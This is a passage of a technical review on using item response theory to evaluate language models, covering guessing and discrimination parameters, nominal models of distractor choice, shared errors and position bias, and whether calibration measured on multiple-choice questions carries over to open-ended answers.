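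This limit is lower for weaker models, which affects how to interpret LLaMA3's AUROCs of 0.58 in Yoruba and 0.72 in Spanish. If the model either knew an answer or guessed among four options, its accuracy implies that it knew about 3% of the Yoruba questions and 36% of the Spanish ones. The limits would then be 0.56 for Yoruba and 0.85 for Spanish, so even perfect self-knowledge would produce a low AUROC in Yoruba. The model's Yoruba AUROC is slightly above its limit, which chance or partial knowledge could explain. Its Spanish AUROC is well below the limit, so the shortfall is clearer in Spanish.

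The same problem has distorted research findings on people. Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021), in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, analyzed six experiments in which school and university students took four-option mathematics tests and rated their confidence in each answer. Students with higher scores seemed better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Simulations showed that lucky guesses alone could produce this link, because they lowered measured self-knowledge most for weak students. In a further experiment, the link appeared on multiple-choice questions but not when participants wrote their own answers.

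The same caution applies to Plaut and colleagues' finding that AUROC rises with accuracy across chat models. Some of that rise would occur even if every model's confidence distinguished guesses from other answers equally well.

### Why the guessing parameter is hard to estimate

These calculations took *c* as given. It is hard to estimate from test results because the same results can fit a model with guessing and a model without it. *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model* (Maris and Bechger, 2009) illustrates this with two fictional psychometricians, George and Frederick, whose different models both fit the same data perfectly. The data contain fewer very low scores than the 1PL predicts for a normal distribution of ability. Frederick thinks the weakest students raised their scores by guessing, so he fits a 3PL and finds guessing parameters above zero.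 George thinks the weakest students never took the test, so he keeps the 1PL, cuts off the bottom of the ability distribution and finds no guessing.

The algebra behind this is short. Write *t* for e^θ and suppose that every question has a discrimination of 1. The 3PL then becomes

P = (*t* + *g*) / (*t* + *g* + *h*), with *g* = *c* × e^*b* and *h* = (1 − *c*) × e^*b*

Adding the same amount to every test taker's *t* and subtracting it from every question's *g* leaves P unchanged. Suppose a test taker has *t* = 1 and a question has *c* = 0.25 and e^*b* = 4. Then *g* = 1 and *h* = 3, and the chance of success is 2/5. Moving 1 from *g* to *t* gives *t* = 2 and *g* = 0, and the chance is still 2/5. The first pair of values fits Frederick's description of a weaker test taker who guesses, and the second fits George's description of a stronger one who never guesses.

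This exact exchange is possible only when the discrimination parameters are equal. San Martín, González and Tuerlinckx (2015), in *On the Unidentifiability of the Fixed-Effects 3PL Model*, claimed more broadly that the data never determine the 3PL's question parameters, which therefore have no empirical interpretation. They corrected a condition of one theorem in an erratum later that year. Wu overturned the broader claim in 2016, as Noventa, Ye and colleagues (2024) recount in *On the Identifiability of 3- and 4-Parameter Item Response Theory Models*. Four test takers with different abilities and two questions with different discriminations are enough to determine the parameters, apart from the usual freedom to shift and stretch the ability scale.

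Wu's result assumes that the probabilities are known, but a real test gives only a limited number of right and wrong answers. Noventa and colleagues describe how a change in slope can offset a small change in *c*, so that very different parameters fit almost equally well. Here are two such questions.

| Ability θ | *a* = 1.5, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.25 | *a* = 1.4, *b* = −0.35, *c* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
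| 0 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The difference between these questions shows clearly only in the answers of weak test takers. Anyone who tested only average and strong ones would need thousands of answers to tell the questions apart, and with fewer might conclude either that a quarter of guesses succeed or that none do. *Sequential Estimation in Item Calibration with A Two-Stage Design* (2012) explains that each parameter needs test takers from a different part of the ability range, and that estimating *c* means finding where the curve levels off at the bottom. *Scalable Learning of Item Response Theory Models* (2024) describes a similar difficulty in measuring people, since high ability and a large guessing chance look alike.

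Studies of language models often lack the weak test takers they would need, as George's explanation assumes. Dhar and colleagues chose the top instruction-tuned models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, started with thousands of models from a public leaderboard but removed the weakest 0.1% because their answers made the 3PL estimates unstable.

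Researchers can fix *c* instead of estimating it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) estimates the abilities of 114 models with *c* set to one half or one quarter, depending on the number of options. Maris and Bechger proposed letting test takers say that they don't know. If Frederick is right, everyone who knows the answer will give it and everyone else will decline, so there will be no wrong answers. That pattern would strongly support the guessing explanation, and George would struggle to account for it.

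### What the parameter measures in language models

Even an accurate estimate of *c* may not measure guessing. Li and colleagues warn that in language models, *c* can reflect a preference for certain answers, the wording of the prompt, the way the model generates text, memorization, or learned shortcuts.

If weak models choose "A" whenever they are unsure, questions whose correct answer is A will have a *c* close to 1, and all others will have a *c* close to 0. The average across a balanced four-option test is still 0.25, the same as for random guessing, even though no model guessed at random. Memorization can also raise *c* for individual questions, because a weak model that saw a question in training may answer it correctly regardless of difficulty.

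Distractors can also push *c* below the chance rate. *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory* (2010) fitted the 3PL to students' answers on a multiple-choice physics test and found a *c* of 0 for one question, which suggested that a strong distractor was drawing weak students away from the correct answer. Land and Bikel note that the same could happen with language models. Confirming this explanation requires a model of each option, because the 3PL uses only whether an answer was right.

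More evidence comes from open-ended questions. Dhar and colleagues fitted the 3PL to about 100 language models on two translated benchmarks, the multiple-choice Global MMLU and MGSM, a set of open-ended mathematics problems. To check whether *c* was consistent, they ranked the questions by it in each language and compared the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. W was 0.41 on MGSM and 0.37 to 0.55 across the subject areas of Global MMLU. The MGSM estimates therefore reflect some stable property of the problems other than the chance of picking the right answer from a list, although Dhar and colleagues suspect that the estimates themselves are near zero.

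If *c* mainly captured random guessing, including it should help most on tests whose questions have few options. Li and colleagues compared the 2PL and 3PL in an adaptive test, which picks questions that are informative at the language model's estimated ability and stops once the standard error of that estimate is small enough. They measured how much each adaptive test's ability estimates differed from estimates based on all the questions. The table shows their results under the strictest stopping rule.

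| Benchmark | Questions used, 3PL / 2PL | Error in ability, 3PL / 2PL | Error in accuracy, 3PL / 2PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 / 61 | 0.064 / 0.078 | 0.023 / 0.049 |
| ARC | 89 / 135 | 0.084 / 0.076 | 0.032 / 0.068 |
| HellaSwag | 41 / 81 | 0.157 / 0.141 | 0.020 / 0.035 |
| WinoGrande | 70 / 198 | 0.155 / 0.121 | 0.048 / 0.025 |
| GSM8K | 70 / 100 | 0.150 / 0.132 | 0.039 / 0.036 |

The 3PL was clearly better only on TruthfulQA. On the other benchmarks, the 2PL estimated ability slightly better but needed more questions, so the comparison isn't like for like. The 3PL predicted overall accuracy better on ARC and HellaSwag. On GSM8K, whose mathematics problems are open-ended, the two were almost equal, as the guessing interpretation would predict. Guessing should matter most on WinoGrande, which has only two options, but the 2PL predicted accuracy better there at every stopping rule,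 using more questions each time. Li and colleagues conclude that the 3PL is a flexible choice rather than a requirement.

### What discrimination shows about benchmarks

A question's discrimination parameter affects how much the answer counts toward a model's estimated ability. In Li and colleagues' study, two models both got 83.3% of WinoGrande right but received ability estimates of 1.2 and 0.6. The first had done better on harder, more discriminating questions. Rankings by ability were also more consistent than rankings by accuracy. When the researchers split WinoGrande at random into two halves, the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.981 for ability and 0.943 for accuracy.

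That consistency doesn't extend to the discrimination parameters in other languages. Dhar and colleagues found that questions kept much of their order of difficulty after translation, with a W of 0.52 on MGSM under the 3PL, but the W for discrimination was only 0.18. They then tested how well the most informative half of the questions reproduced the ranking of models on the full benchmark. On Global MMLU, for models left out of the fitting, the median correlation was 1.00 when they selected questions by difficulty alone, 0.83 with discrimination added and 0.69 with both discrimination and guessing. Item response models with more parameters fit the answers better in most cases, but using them to select questions produced worse short tests.

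The number of test takers may explain some of the instability. *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation* used an average of 2,860 student responses per question, and never fewer than 860. Dhar and colleagues had only about 100 per question, although their estimates agreed well when refitted on separate halves of the models. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimated four parameters for each of 41,871 questions from just 12 models. Its individual estimates are less trustworthy than its broad finding that even the hardest questions rarely had a difficulty above 1, while the best models, from around 2024, had abilities above 3. Questions that far below a model's ability provide little information about it and leave few wrong answers with which to test its confidence.

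The fourth parameter in that study is a ceiling, the chance that an extremely able test taker gives the answer marked as correct. Land and Bikel used it to find faulty answer keys. Stronger models choose the marked answer more often when the key is right and less often when it is wrong. They fitted each of 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once at 0, and flagged those where 0 fitted better. One faulty answer, to a question on Japanese business etiquette, was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

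GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions to be mislabeled after weighing several strong models' assessments. Errors that all these models share could have distorted this result. Questions without a single best answer were more common further down the list.

Faulty answer keys distort calibration at high confidence, the opposite end from lucky guesses. Suppose a model is right on 99% of the answers it gives with 99% confidence, but 3% of the keys are wrong. It will match the key only about 96% of the time and appear overconfident by three points. A wrong key also reduces AUROC, because a correct answer given with high confidence is scored as an error.

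### From correctness to confidence

All of these IRT models are fitted to a table of right and wrong answers, which doesn't record how confident anyone was, so neither *c* nor *a* measures self-knowledge directly.

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, took four-option questions from a US national school assessment, along with 3PL parameters fitted to students' answers. For each question, they compared an average student's chance of answering correctly, calculated from these parameters, with the probability that each of 18 language models assigned to the correct option. They averaged the models' probabilities over four orderings of the options to reduce the effect of any preference for a particular letter.

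The larger models put almost all their probability on one option. The researchers flattened the probabilities to match the spread of students' answers as closely as possible, but the correlations with the 3PL's predictions remained weak. On some fourth-grade history questions the correlations were negative, so the models tended to be more confident in the right answer when the question was harder for students. However, the study tested whether models resemble students. A model that knows more history than a ten-year-old should be more confident, and it can be well calibrated without finding the same questions difficult.

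Researchers could connect item response theory more closely to self-knowledge by fitting curves to language models' own answers. Each curve gives a particular model's chance of success on a particular question, which can be compared with the confidence the model reports. On the example question with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, a model with an ability of −2 should report 29% confidence with four options and 5% without any. The comparison would show whether the model's confidence responds correctly to difficulty and to the presence of answer options.

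But a model could match the curve and still lack self-knowledge. The curve's prediction is an average over the cases in which a model of that ability knows the answer and those in which it guesses. If all 100 questions in the earlier example had the same parameters, the prediction would be 0.55 for each, which is what version one reports. Version two's reports would differ from the curve's prediction on every question, because they depend on whether it knows the answer to that question.

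## What does the choice of a wrong option reveal about a model's uncertainty?

Under right-or-wrong scoring, a model that slightly preferred a wrong option to the correct one gets the same zero as a model that had no idea. The option each model chose can help distinguish them, because weak and strong test takers tend to choose different distractors. Psychometricians have had statistical models of this pattern since the 1970s, and researchers recently adapted one to the probabilities that language models assign to each option.

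### A separate curve for every option

Bock (1972), in *Estimating item parameters and latent ability*, proposed what psychometricians now call the *nominal response model*. It gives every option *k* its own slope *a*ₖ and intercept *m*ₖ:

P(option *k*) = exp(*a*ₖθ + *m*ₖ) / sum over all options *j* of exp(*a*ⱼθ + *m*ⱼ)

The intercept sets how attractive the option is to a test taker of average ability (θ = 0). The slope sets how that attractiveness changes as ability rises, so the key should have the highest slope. Here is a four-option question with A as the key.

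| Option | Slope | Intercept | θ = −2 | θ = 0 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (key) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| C | −0.4 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| D | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

At θ = 0 the slope terms are zero. The exponentials of the four intercepts are 1, 1.649, 1 and 0.607, which add up to 4.255, so the key's probability is 1 / 4.255 = 0.235. Option B has the highest probability, at 0.39.

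At θ = −2, the probability of choosing the correct answer is 0.02, far below the 0.25 expected from blind guessing. The nominal model can produce this result because it allows weak test takers to prefer good distractors to the correct answer, while a three-parameter logistic (3PL) model with a guessing parameter of 0.25 can't.

The distractors also differ as evidence of the test taker's ability. Someone at θ = −2 is about 40 times as likely to choose D as someone at θ = 2, but the stronger test taker is 1.4 times as likely to choose B. An examiner who records only "wrong" has to treat both choices as the same evidence, since all that remains is that the weaker test taker is about 3.4 times as likely to answer incorrectly.

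The Fisher information measures the gain from recording the chosen option. In the nominal model it equals the variance of the slopes, weighted by the options' probabilities. At θ = −2 it is 0.17 if the examiner records the option and 0.05 if they record only right or wrong. The two values are 0.37 and 0.25 at θ = 0, and 0.20 and 0.18 at θ = 2. Bock found the same pattern in a large set of answers to 20 vocabulary questions. Recording the options made ability estimates substantially more precise below the median and left their precision about the same above it.

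These curves alone don't show how uncertain any one test taker is. The 0.39 for option B could mean that every average test taker gives B a 39% chance of being right, or that 39% of them are certain of B and the rest are certain of another option. Recorded choices fit both cases equally well, but with language models, researchers can separate them by fitting the curves to each model's probabilities for all the options.

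### Adding guesses

The nominal model is unrealistic at the lowest abilities. As ability falls, the probability of choosing the option with the lowest slope approaches one, so the weakest test takers would all choose that wrong option and never guess correctly. Ormerod and Kim (2026), in *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities*, count it as a limitation of both the nominal model and the 2PL that the probability of choosing the correct answer falls towards zero.

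Thissen and Steinberg's multiple-choice model, published in 1984, corrects this by adding a hidden "don't know" state with its own slope and intercept. Kreitchmann, Abad and Ponsoda (2018), in *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions*, write it as

P(option *k*) = P(thinks *k* is right) + P(doesn't know) × *d*ₖ

Here *d*ₖ is the share of guesses that go to option *k*. Suppose the "don't know" state in the example has a slope of −2 and an intercept of −1, and guesses are spread evenly over the four options. The probability of choosing the key is then 0.23 at θ = −3, 0.14 at θ = −1, 0.24 at θ = 0 and 0.71 at θ = 2. The weakest test takers guess and do almost as well as chance, while slightly more able ones do worse because they know enough to find a distractor convincing.

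*The Nedelsky Model for Multiple Choice Items* (2003) offers another account of wrong choices, in which a test taker crosses out the options they recognize as wrong and guesses among the rest. A wrong choice then shows only that the test taker failed to rule that option out. Because test takers in this model never cross out the correct answer, the model can't explain a score below chance.

Distractors may provide less extra information than they appear to. García-Pérez (2014), in *Multiple-Choice Tests*, compared these approaches on real and simulated data and attributed the nominal model's apparent advantage to its unsuitable structure. Thissen and Steinberg's model outperformed the 3PL only when a distractor's popularity first rose and then fell as ability increased, as B's does in the example. García-Pérez reported that real tests taken by people rarely show this pattern.

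### Shared mistakes and answering habits

Language models often choose the same wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same distractor 87% of the time on average. Two models choosing at random among three distractors would agree a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models shared so many errors. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but this isn't good evidence of collective knowledge, because 15 independent random guessers would reach 98.7% on four-option questions.

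*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more on their errors when they are individually accurate, or when they share a developer or base architecture. It suggests that more accurate models may prefer some wrong answers because those answers are closer to correct. Option B in the example is one such answer. Models can therefore agree on a wrong answer because of partial knowledge or a common misconception, and in either case their agreement will mislead a user who takes it as a sign of certainty.

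Other wrong choices have little to do with the question. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the results of 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult reasoning tasks. On 250 yes/no questions about who is lying, BgGPT got all 122 questions with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. Another model, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse. Both scored close to 50%, as models that always give the same answer would.

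In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested 24 models on 500 MMLU questions and moved each correct answer through all four letter positions. With the answers in their original order, the smallest Llama model, Llama-3.2-1B, chose "A" in 81% of its replies. Across all the models, the strongest pattern beyond overall skill depended on the letter of the correct answer and hardly at all on the question. A statistical model in which letter preferences affected only guesses didn't explain this pattern. One in which they affected every answer came closer but missed some details.

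### A nominal model for language models

Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, built these habits into a nominal response model for language models, which they call LLM-NRM. They first change each option's score:

*u*ₖ = *s*(*a*ₖθ + *m*ₖ + δₖ)

The *sharpness* *s* is a property of the language model and is the same for every question. Values above 1 concentrate the model's probability on its most probable option, and values below 1 spread it out. The *position preference* δₖ raises or lowers an option's probability based on its place in the list, regardless of its content.

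A *fallback* term covers questions that are too hard for the language model:

P(option *k*) is proportional to exp[(1 − *G*)*u*ₖ + *G*ρₖ]

*G* is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows as the question's difficulty exceeds the model's ability. ρₖ describes which positions the model favors when it no longer responds to the content. The 3PL can't represent how models differ in these ways, because it gives each question a single guessing parameter that applies to every model.

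Fei and colleagues fitted LLM-NRM to 189 language models, from 70 million to 235 billion parameters, on 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks, with two to ten options per question. To test the fit, they hid a fifth of the model–question pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The table compares LLM-NRM with Bock's original and with the four-parameter IRT model, the best of the models that use only whether each answer was right or wrong. The last row gives the rank correlation between 48 models' estimated abilities and their scores on Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies to open-ended prompts.

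| Measure | LLM-NRM | Four-parameter IRT | Bock's model, fitted to choices | Bock's model, fitted to probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen option predicted | 0.707 | 0.643 | 0.670 | 0.657 |
| Right or wrong predicted | 0.840 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.816 |
| Correlation with Arena | 0.920 | 0.885 | 0.831 | 0.766 |

The four-parameter model doesn't distinguish between distractors, so the researchers split its probability of a wrong answer among them according to how often other models had chosen each one. It still predicted the chosen option less well than LLM-NRM. Bock's model was only slightly better than the four-parameter model at this, and worse at predicting whether an answer was right. Much of LLM-NRM's advantage therefore comes from its description of the language models' habits.

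Raw accuracy had a correlation of 0.866 with the Arena scores, 0.054 lower than LLM-NRM's. With only 48 models, the standard errors are 0.024 for raw accuracy and 0.015 for LLM-NRM. Arena also measures which replies people prefer rather than which are correct.

Fei and colleagues calculated that recording the chosen option gave, on average, 101% more Fisher information per question than recording correctness alone. They used the nominal part of their model, so García-Pérez's objection applies to this figure. They also found that many recent benchmarks have more than one distractor per question that becomes the most likely choice at some level of ability. The nominal formula makes the probability of every option with an intermediate slope rise and then fall as ability increases, which may explain why this finding resembles the pattern that García-Pérez rarely saw in human tests.

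A further experiment depends less on that calculation. Fei and colleagues fixed the questions' parameters using some of the language models, then estimated the ability of the others from their wrong answers alone. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the ranking based on all the information, compared with 0.979 when they used only whether each answer was right or wrong. The choice of distractor may not explain all of the 0.943 correlation, since which questions a model gets wrong is also a clue to its ability. Still, such a high correlation would be very unlikely if wrong choices were random noise.

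The richer data also make shorter tests possible. LLM-NRM's ranking of new models from 41 well-chosen questions had a Kendall correlation of 0.85 with the ranking from the full set.

### Does sharpness separate confidence from ability?

Sharpness is the most interesting part of LLM-NRM for studying calibration. Fei and colleagues intended it to capture how confidently a language model expresses its preferences, separately from what it knows. On the example question, a model at θ = 0 with no position preference or fallback has a confidence of 0.39 in option B if its sharpness is 1, and 0.67 if its sharpness is 3. The model has the same ability and makes the same wrong choice in both cases.

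One number per model might work, because lowering a model's sharpness is the same operation as the single fixed flattening that largely repaired one of Kadavath and colleagues' models.

But sharpness and ability are hard to tell apart. Both multiply the slope, so on a question where every intercept is zero, a model with ability 1 and sharpness 2 has the same option scores as one with ability 2 and sharpness 1. Nonzero intercepts distinguish them, because sharpness also multiplies the intercepts and ability doesn't. The estimate of a model's confidence therefore depends on having the right intercepts.

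Fei and colleagues tested each term by removing it and refitting the model. Log-loss in the table is the average penalty for giving a low probability to what happened, so lower is better.

| Version | Right or wrong predicted | Log-loss, right or wrong | Chosen option predicted | Log-loss, option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LLM-NRM | 0.8395 | 0.3542 | 0.7070 | 0.8181 |
| No sharpness | 0.8383 | 0.3538 | 0.7042 | 0.8202 |
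| No position preference | 0.8382 | 0.3568 | 0.7056 | 0.8194 |
| No fallback | 0.8380 | 0.3570 | 0.7054 | 0.8198 |
| None of the three | 0.8161 | 0.3893 | 0.6567 | 0.9393 |

Removing sharpness barely changes the fit, and log-loss on correctness improves slightly, though by no more than the variation between test runs. Removing all three terms worsens the fit much more than the separate removals suggest, apparently because their effects overlap. For example, if a model's fallback pattern is even, the fallback weight flattens its probabilities just as a lower sharpness would. It is therefore risky to interpret any one model's fitted sharpness as its level of confidence.

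The Arena correlations also support the idea. When Fei and colleagues fitted Bock's model to full probabilities instead of choices, its correlation fell from 0.831 to 0.766, which suggests that differences in confidence were distorting its ability estimates. LLM-NRM uses the same probabilities and reaches 0.920. The three terms together seem to remove much of the distortion, but the comparison doesn't show how much of this is due to sharpness.

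Even a perfect estimate of sharpness wouldn't measure calibration, because a sharpness that suits a strong model would make a weak one badly overconfident. Fei and colleagues didn't compare their sharpness estimates with ECE or any other measure of calibration. A more direct test of whether the method separates sharpness from ability would compare a language model before and after training that changes its confidence but not its knowledge. If the separation works, estimated sharpness should change and estimated ability should stay the same.

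### One ability, one token

LLM-NRM describes each language model's ability with a single number, so it can't represent a model that is strong in one subject and weak in another. Luo and colleagues compared two models, based on Phi and DeepSeek, whose totals differed by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761, yet exactly one of the two was right on 2,158 questions. Equally able models would also disagree on many questions by chance, but less systematically than these did. The Phi model correctly answered 92% of the questions on adjective order and 22% of those on geometric shapes, while the DeepSeek model got 56% on both. In a separate group of 100 models, allowing for such strengths and weaknesses lowered the Brier score of predictions from 0.112 to 0.105.

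Ali found much less evidence of a second skill on MMLU. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four orderings, only a marginal pattern remained, and it depended on a few models. However, Ali's test would usually have missed a second skill half as strong as the main one. BIG-Bench Hard also mixes more varied tasks than MMLU, so assuming a single skill may be reasonable for some benchmarks but not others.

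For LLM-NRM, Fei and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of each option letter at the first token after the prompt, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. For some commercial models, they had probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, and they counted any missing option as zero. Reasoning before answering could change a model's confidence, either by leading it to rule out a distractor it initially favored or by making it more confident in that distractor.

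The fit used no open-ended answers. Each curve describes an option that a test writer supplied, and the nominal formula assumes that the ratio of two options' probabilities doesn't depend on the other options, an assumption that often fails for language models. The curves therefore can't predict a model's confidence if the test writer replaces a distractor, let alone if the model has to produce the answer itself.

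## Does calibration measured on multiple choice carry over to open-ended answers?

Three results of a multiple-choice test might carry over to open-ended answers: a model's ECE, the ranking of several models by ECE, and the ranking of questions by a model's confidence. One can carry over without the others. For example, a model might become overconfident by 40 points without the options, yet still be most confident on the questions it gets right. To test what carries over, researchers have to ask models the same questions in both formats, because two different question sets would also differ in subject and difficulty.

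### SimpleQA with and without options

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested nine models this way on three sets of factual questions. SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions and is deliberately hard, FaVIQ is of medium difficulty, and TriviaQA is the easiest. In the open-ended version, the model wrote an answer and stated its confidence. In the multiple-choice version, it saw the same question with the correct answer and three distractors in random order, and again stated its confidence. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers and wrote the distractors, which matched the type of the correct answer, so a question about a date came with three wrong dates.

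The table gives results on SimpleQA. Each pair of numbers lists the open-ended result first and the multiple-choice result second. The last column adds accuracy and ECE, both as percentages.

| Model | Correct (%) | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1 / 73.4 | 0.450 / 0.037 | 80 / 77 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20.4 / 65.4 | 0.612 / 0.165 | 82 / 82 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 12.7 / 55.8 | 0.760 / 0.239 | 89 / 80 |
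| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5 / 47.4 | 0.750 / 0.320 | 83 / 79 |
| QwQ-32B | 7.6 / 51.7 | 0.680 / 0.253 | 76 / 77 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 6.7 / 50.3 | 0.631 / 0.285 | 70 / 79 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 5.6 / 44.6 | 0.799 / 0.367 | 85 / 81 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.5 / 45.6 | 0.799 / 0.367 | 85 / 82 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 4.8 / 44.0 | 0.810 / 0.361 | 86 / 80 |

GPT-4o looks almost perfectly calibrated with answer options, but its confidence is off by 45 points on average when it answers the same questions without them. Every other model's expected calibration error (ECE) also fell sharply with options, so on hard factual questions, multiple-choice ECE is a very poor estimate of open-ended ECE.

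### Accuracy rose to meet confidence

Chhikara based the experiment on a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident if they consider alternative answers before deciding. If options had the same effect on language models, the models' confidence should fall. The last column of the table suggests that it mostly didn't.

ECE doesn't let overconfidence in one group of answers cancel underconfidence in another, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy. Average confidence must therefore lie between accuracy minus ECE and accuracy plus ECE, and it equals the upper limit if no group is underconfident. For GPT-4o, the upper limit is 80% without options and 77% with them. The lower limit with options is 70%.

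Accuracy minus ECE is negative for GPT-4o's open-ended answers, so the lower limit doesn't constrain average confidence there. But an ECE of 0.450 on such hard questions almost certainly comes from overconfidence, which would put average confidence close to the upper limit of 80%. If so, GPT-4o's confidence was 3 to 10 points lower with the options than without them, while its accuracy was 38 points higher. GPT-4o didn't attempt 7.9% of the open-ended questions, and if the ECE leaves those out, the upper limit rises to 83%, which makes little difference.

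With options, accuracy and ECE add up to between 77% and 82% for all nine models, although accuracy ranges from 44% to 73%. If every model had stated 80% confidence in every answer, its ECE would be 0.80 minus its accuracy, which is 0.326 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.360 for LLaMA-3-8B. Their actual ECEs are 0.320 and 0.361, and this crude prediction is within about 0.03 of the actual value for all nine models.

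The models' ECEs would look much the same if they had given the same confidence score every time, though this doesn't prove that they did. A GPT-4o that always reported 77% would have an ECE of 0.036 on SimpleQA with options and 0.419 without, close to the actual 0.037 and 0.450. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, warn that ECE can stay low when a model's confidences collapse into a narrow range near its average accuracy. The prompts may have contributed to the similar scores, since both versions contained similar example confidence scores that the models could have copied.

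Chhikara recommends structured prompts with distractors as one way to make models more reliable. These prompts improve accuracy, but in this experiment they always included the right answer. Someone who wants to know who won an award in 2010 can't write such a prompt without already knowing the winner.

### More than lucky guesses

Lucky guesses explain some of the rise in accuracy. If GPT-4o knew the answers to the 35.1% of questions it got right without options and guessed among four options on the rest, it would score about 51% (35.1 + 64.9/4). It scored 73.4%, so guessing leaves 22 points unexplained. For GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives 31.4%, which is 16 points below its actual score.

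Chhikara also counted 1,569 questions that GPT-4o got wrong without options but right with them, and 137 with the reverse result. The difference, 1,432, is smaller than the total gain of about 1,656 correct answers, so the counts apparently leave out questions that GPT-4o hadn't attempted without options. It had attempted and missed about 2,465 questions without options. With options, it got 64% of these right, whereas random guessing would have got 25% right.

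One likely reason is that a model can see from the list of options that its first answer was wrong. A leading model in Chhikara's study was asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and it named Geoffrey Hinton with 93% confidence. The correct answer is Michio Sugeno. If Hinton isn't among the four options, the model has to drop the answer it was almost sure of and choose again. It may then pick Sugeno because it vaguely associates the name with the award, or because the other three names are implausible. The multiple-choice test would not record that the model had been 93% confident in a wrong answer.

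Partial knowledge, weak distractors and strict grading of the open-ended answers could all contribute to the 22 points, and we can't tell from the totals how much each one contributes. A test that shows the options without the question would help, because any score above 25% would have to come from the options alone.

The chance calculation assumes that a model that can produce an answer will also recognize it in a list, but GPT-4o chose the wrong option on 9% of the questions it had answered correctly in open-ended form, and GPT-4o-mini did so on 30%. Some of GPT-4o-mini's few correct open-ended answers may also have been guesses, such as a plausible year, or wrong answers that the grader marked correct. A correct open-ended answer is therefore inconclusive evidence of knowledge, though better evidence than a correct choice from a list.

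### When the list adds little

The two formats should agree more closely when a model can answer nearly every question. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o got 89.7% right without options and 95.6% with them, and its ECE hardly changed, from 0.071 to 0.083. GPT-4-turbo's ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.048. No other model's calibration got worse with options on any of the three question sets.

Chhikara suggests that the options inflated the models' confidence on questions that were already easy. GPT-4o's results don't fit that explanation well. It answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, so even if it had reported 100% confidence every time, it would have been overconfident by only 4.4 points on average. Its ECE is 8.3 points, so part of the error must be underconfidence. A simpler explanation is that accuracy rose again while confidence stayed about the same, and this time accuracy ended up higher than confidence.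 An average confidence of 90% in both formats would be consistent with all of GPT-4o's figures.

The format also appears to matter little in a study of Finnish hospital records. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) gave models the complete breast cancer records of 183 patients and asked for details such as the side of the tumor and the year of diagnosis. Llama-3.1-70B got 95.3% of the 1,664 questions right when it wrote its answers and 95.7% when it chose from a list. Across the 11 models tested both ways, accuracy when choosing from a list ranged from 3.1 points lower to 2.1 points higher than when writing answers.

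This study is weak evidence that options add little when the answer is in a document the model has just read, although the idea is plausible. The prompts for written answers also listed the possible answers, to encourage standard terminology, so the comparison shows only that it makes little difference whether a model writes an answer or selects one when it sees the list in both cases. Saukkoriipi and colleagues also note that the listed options may have made the answers more consistent than they would be for unrestricted questions.

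The study measured calibration only in the multiple-choice version, so it doesn't test whether ECE carries over to open-ended answers. Its results do show why accuracy can't substitute for that test. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B answered 95.7% and 95.0% of the questions correctly, but their ECEs were 0.123 and 0.039. Llama-3.1-70B was underconfident by 12 points on average, while Llama-3.3-70B was overconfident by four. Even if two models had nearly equal accuracy in both formats, their confidence could still change differently when the answer options are removed.

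### A result in the opposite direction

Calibration has also been worse with options than without. In *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5-turbo on CARE-MI, a Chinese set of questions on pregnancy and infant care that exists in three formats. The model's ECE was 0.426 with four options, 0.304 when it wrote a sentence and 0.276 on true/false questions. Li and colleagues concluded that multiple choice made the model most overconfident.

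The position of the correct answer may have caused much of this. When Li and colleagues measured how the number of options affected ECE, they always put the correct answer last, a position GPT-3.5-turbo tended to avoid. In their separate test of option order, the model got only 20% of the CARE-MI questions right when the correct answer was last, which is worse than random guessing. A model that tends to avoid the correct answer's position will look overconfident regardless of its knowledge of infant care.

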